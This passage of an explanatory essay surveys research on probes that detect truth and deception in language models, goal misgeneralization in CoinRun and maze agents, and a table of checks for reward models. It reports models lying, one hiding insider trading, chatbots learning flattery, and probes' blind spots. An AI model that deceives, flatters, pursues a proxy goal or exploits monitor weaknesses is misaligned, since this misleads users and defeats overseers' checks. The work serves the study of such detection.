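Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe. Probes that did well on plain statements often did little better than chance on the same statements with "not" added, which a truth detector should handle easily. They also objected to the reasoning behind the label-free method, because truth isn't the only property that fits its formula. If a statement is widely believed, for example, its negation usually isn't, so a probe for popular belief could fit the formula too.

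Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a stronger version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). For any yes-or-no property of a question, however irrelevant, a probe gets a perfect score of zero if it outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The formula therefore can't distinguish a probe that tracks knowledge from one that tracks any other such property.

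The proof doesn't show whether real probes find such irrelevant properties, so the team also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The label-free methods then tended to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is a negative control of the kind used for X-rays. Alice's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, so detecting it exposed a flaw in the methods.

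Both objections show that these methods don't reliably identify a representation of truth in language models, though one may still exist. Later researchers mostly returned to labelled examples and narrowed the target from truth to deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. The probes had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic tests, including one in which a model hid insider trading, but the researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

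*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen language models also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. To make the families comparable, it describes each internal state by its similarity to 48 shared reference texts. The signal also carried over to other languages and to different ways of eliciting a lie, so a quirk of one model or template is an unlikely explanation. But if every template instructs the model to deceive, a probe could succeed in every test by detecting the instruction, and it would then miss a model that lies without one.

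*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception, but the evidence is mixed. The probe for a particular kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases, and some kinds were easy for many probes to detect. This suggests that the probes partly detect the same general signal of intent to deceive. Most of these experiments used one fairly small model, Gemma 2 9B, and all were in English. It is unknown whether the probes would work on a system that plans and uses tools over many steps.

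Making probes work on data unlike their training data remains a research problem, which *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses. Probes are also hard to evaluate because lies are hard to label. A false answer is a lie only if the model represents it as false, and it is often impossible to tell from a transcript whether it does. A high AUC on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe works in cases where nobody knows whether the model was lying.

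### A proxy that matches throughout training

A system can learn a proxy even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

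The trained agent completed these levels competently. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent had learned to move right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

A performance ceiling could not have revealed which goal the agent had learned, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end earn the same points on every training level, and neither can exceed the maximum. Testing on new levels of the same kind wouldn't help either, since the coin would be in the same place. There was no leakage or labelling error, and the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted.

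Even after the failure was visible, it was unclear what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the one guiding the agent's movement.

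Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often in the test. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its reward on that training data, a loss that would be easy to overlook in a test score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

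The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task, however. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a growing region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not specified whether the target was the colour or the shape, so calling this choice an error requires knowing what the designers intended.

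*CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. An agent kept learning on the changed levels without any reward information from them, and it pursued the coin. This still requires levels where the coin isn't at the end, which a developer who doesn't suspect the proxy may never create.

The experiment implies that validating a chatbot's reward model isn't enough, because a chatbot trained on perfect scores can still learn something that merely coincided with them during training.

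### An order for the checks

It makes sense to check the labels first, because no later test can compensate for labels that lack information about the target. Quick comparisons come next, then tests that intervene on the finished model, and finally tests of the system that the model was built to train.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have experts relabel a sample with more time and better tools | Labels that record how good an answer looks | Errors the experts can't see either |
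| Compare accuracy with the ceiling from annotator agreement | Leakage, or use of individual annotators' habits | Any proxy that leaves accuracy below the ceiling |
| Predict the labels from length, style or the response without its prompt | Proxies available in the data | Proxies nobody listed, and whether the model uses the listed ones |
| Edit one attribute or change the prompt, and compare with people's choices | Dependence of the scores on that attribute | Other attributes, and side effects of the edits |
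| Train a system on the scores and have independent judges examine its outputs | Proxies that grow under training, as length did | Flaws that fool the judges too |
| Test that system where the target and a suspected proxy come apart | Which of the two it pursues | Proxies that still match the target in the new conditions |
| Apply probes to cases that people can't judge | Cases that deserve closer investigation | Lies unlike those in the probe's training data |

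The independent judges shouldn't be language models with the same preferences as the reward model. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, such judges favoured flattery far more than people did, so they could approve of a chatbot that had learned to flatter.

Developers also need to repeat the edits after each repair. When researchers removed one confounder, the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays relied on another. A reward model that can no longer use length may similarly start relying on formatting or tone.
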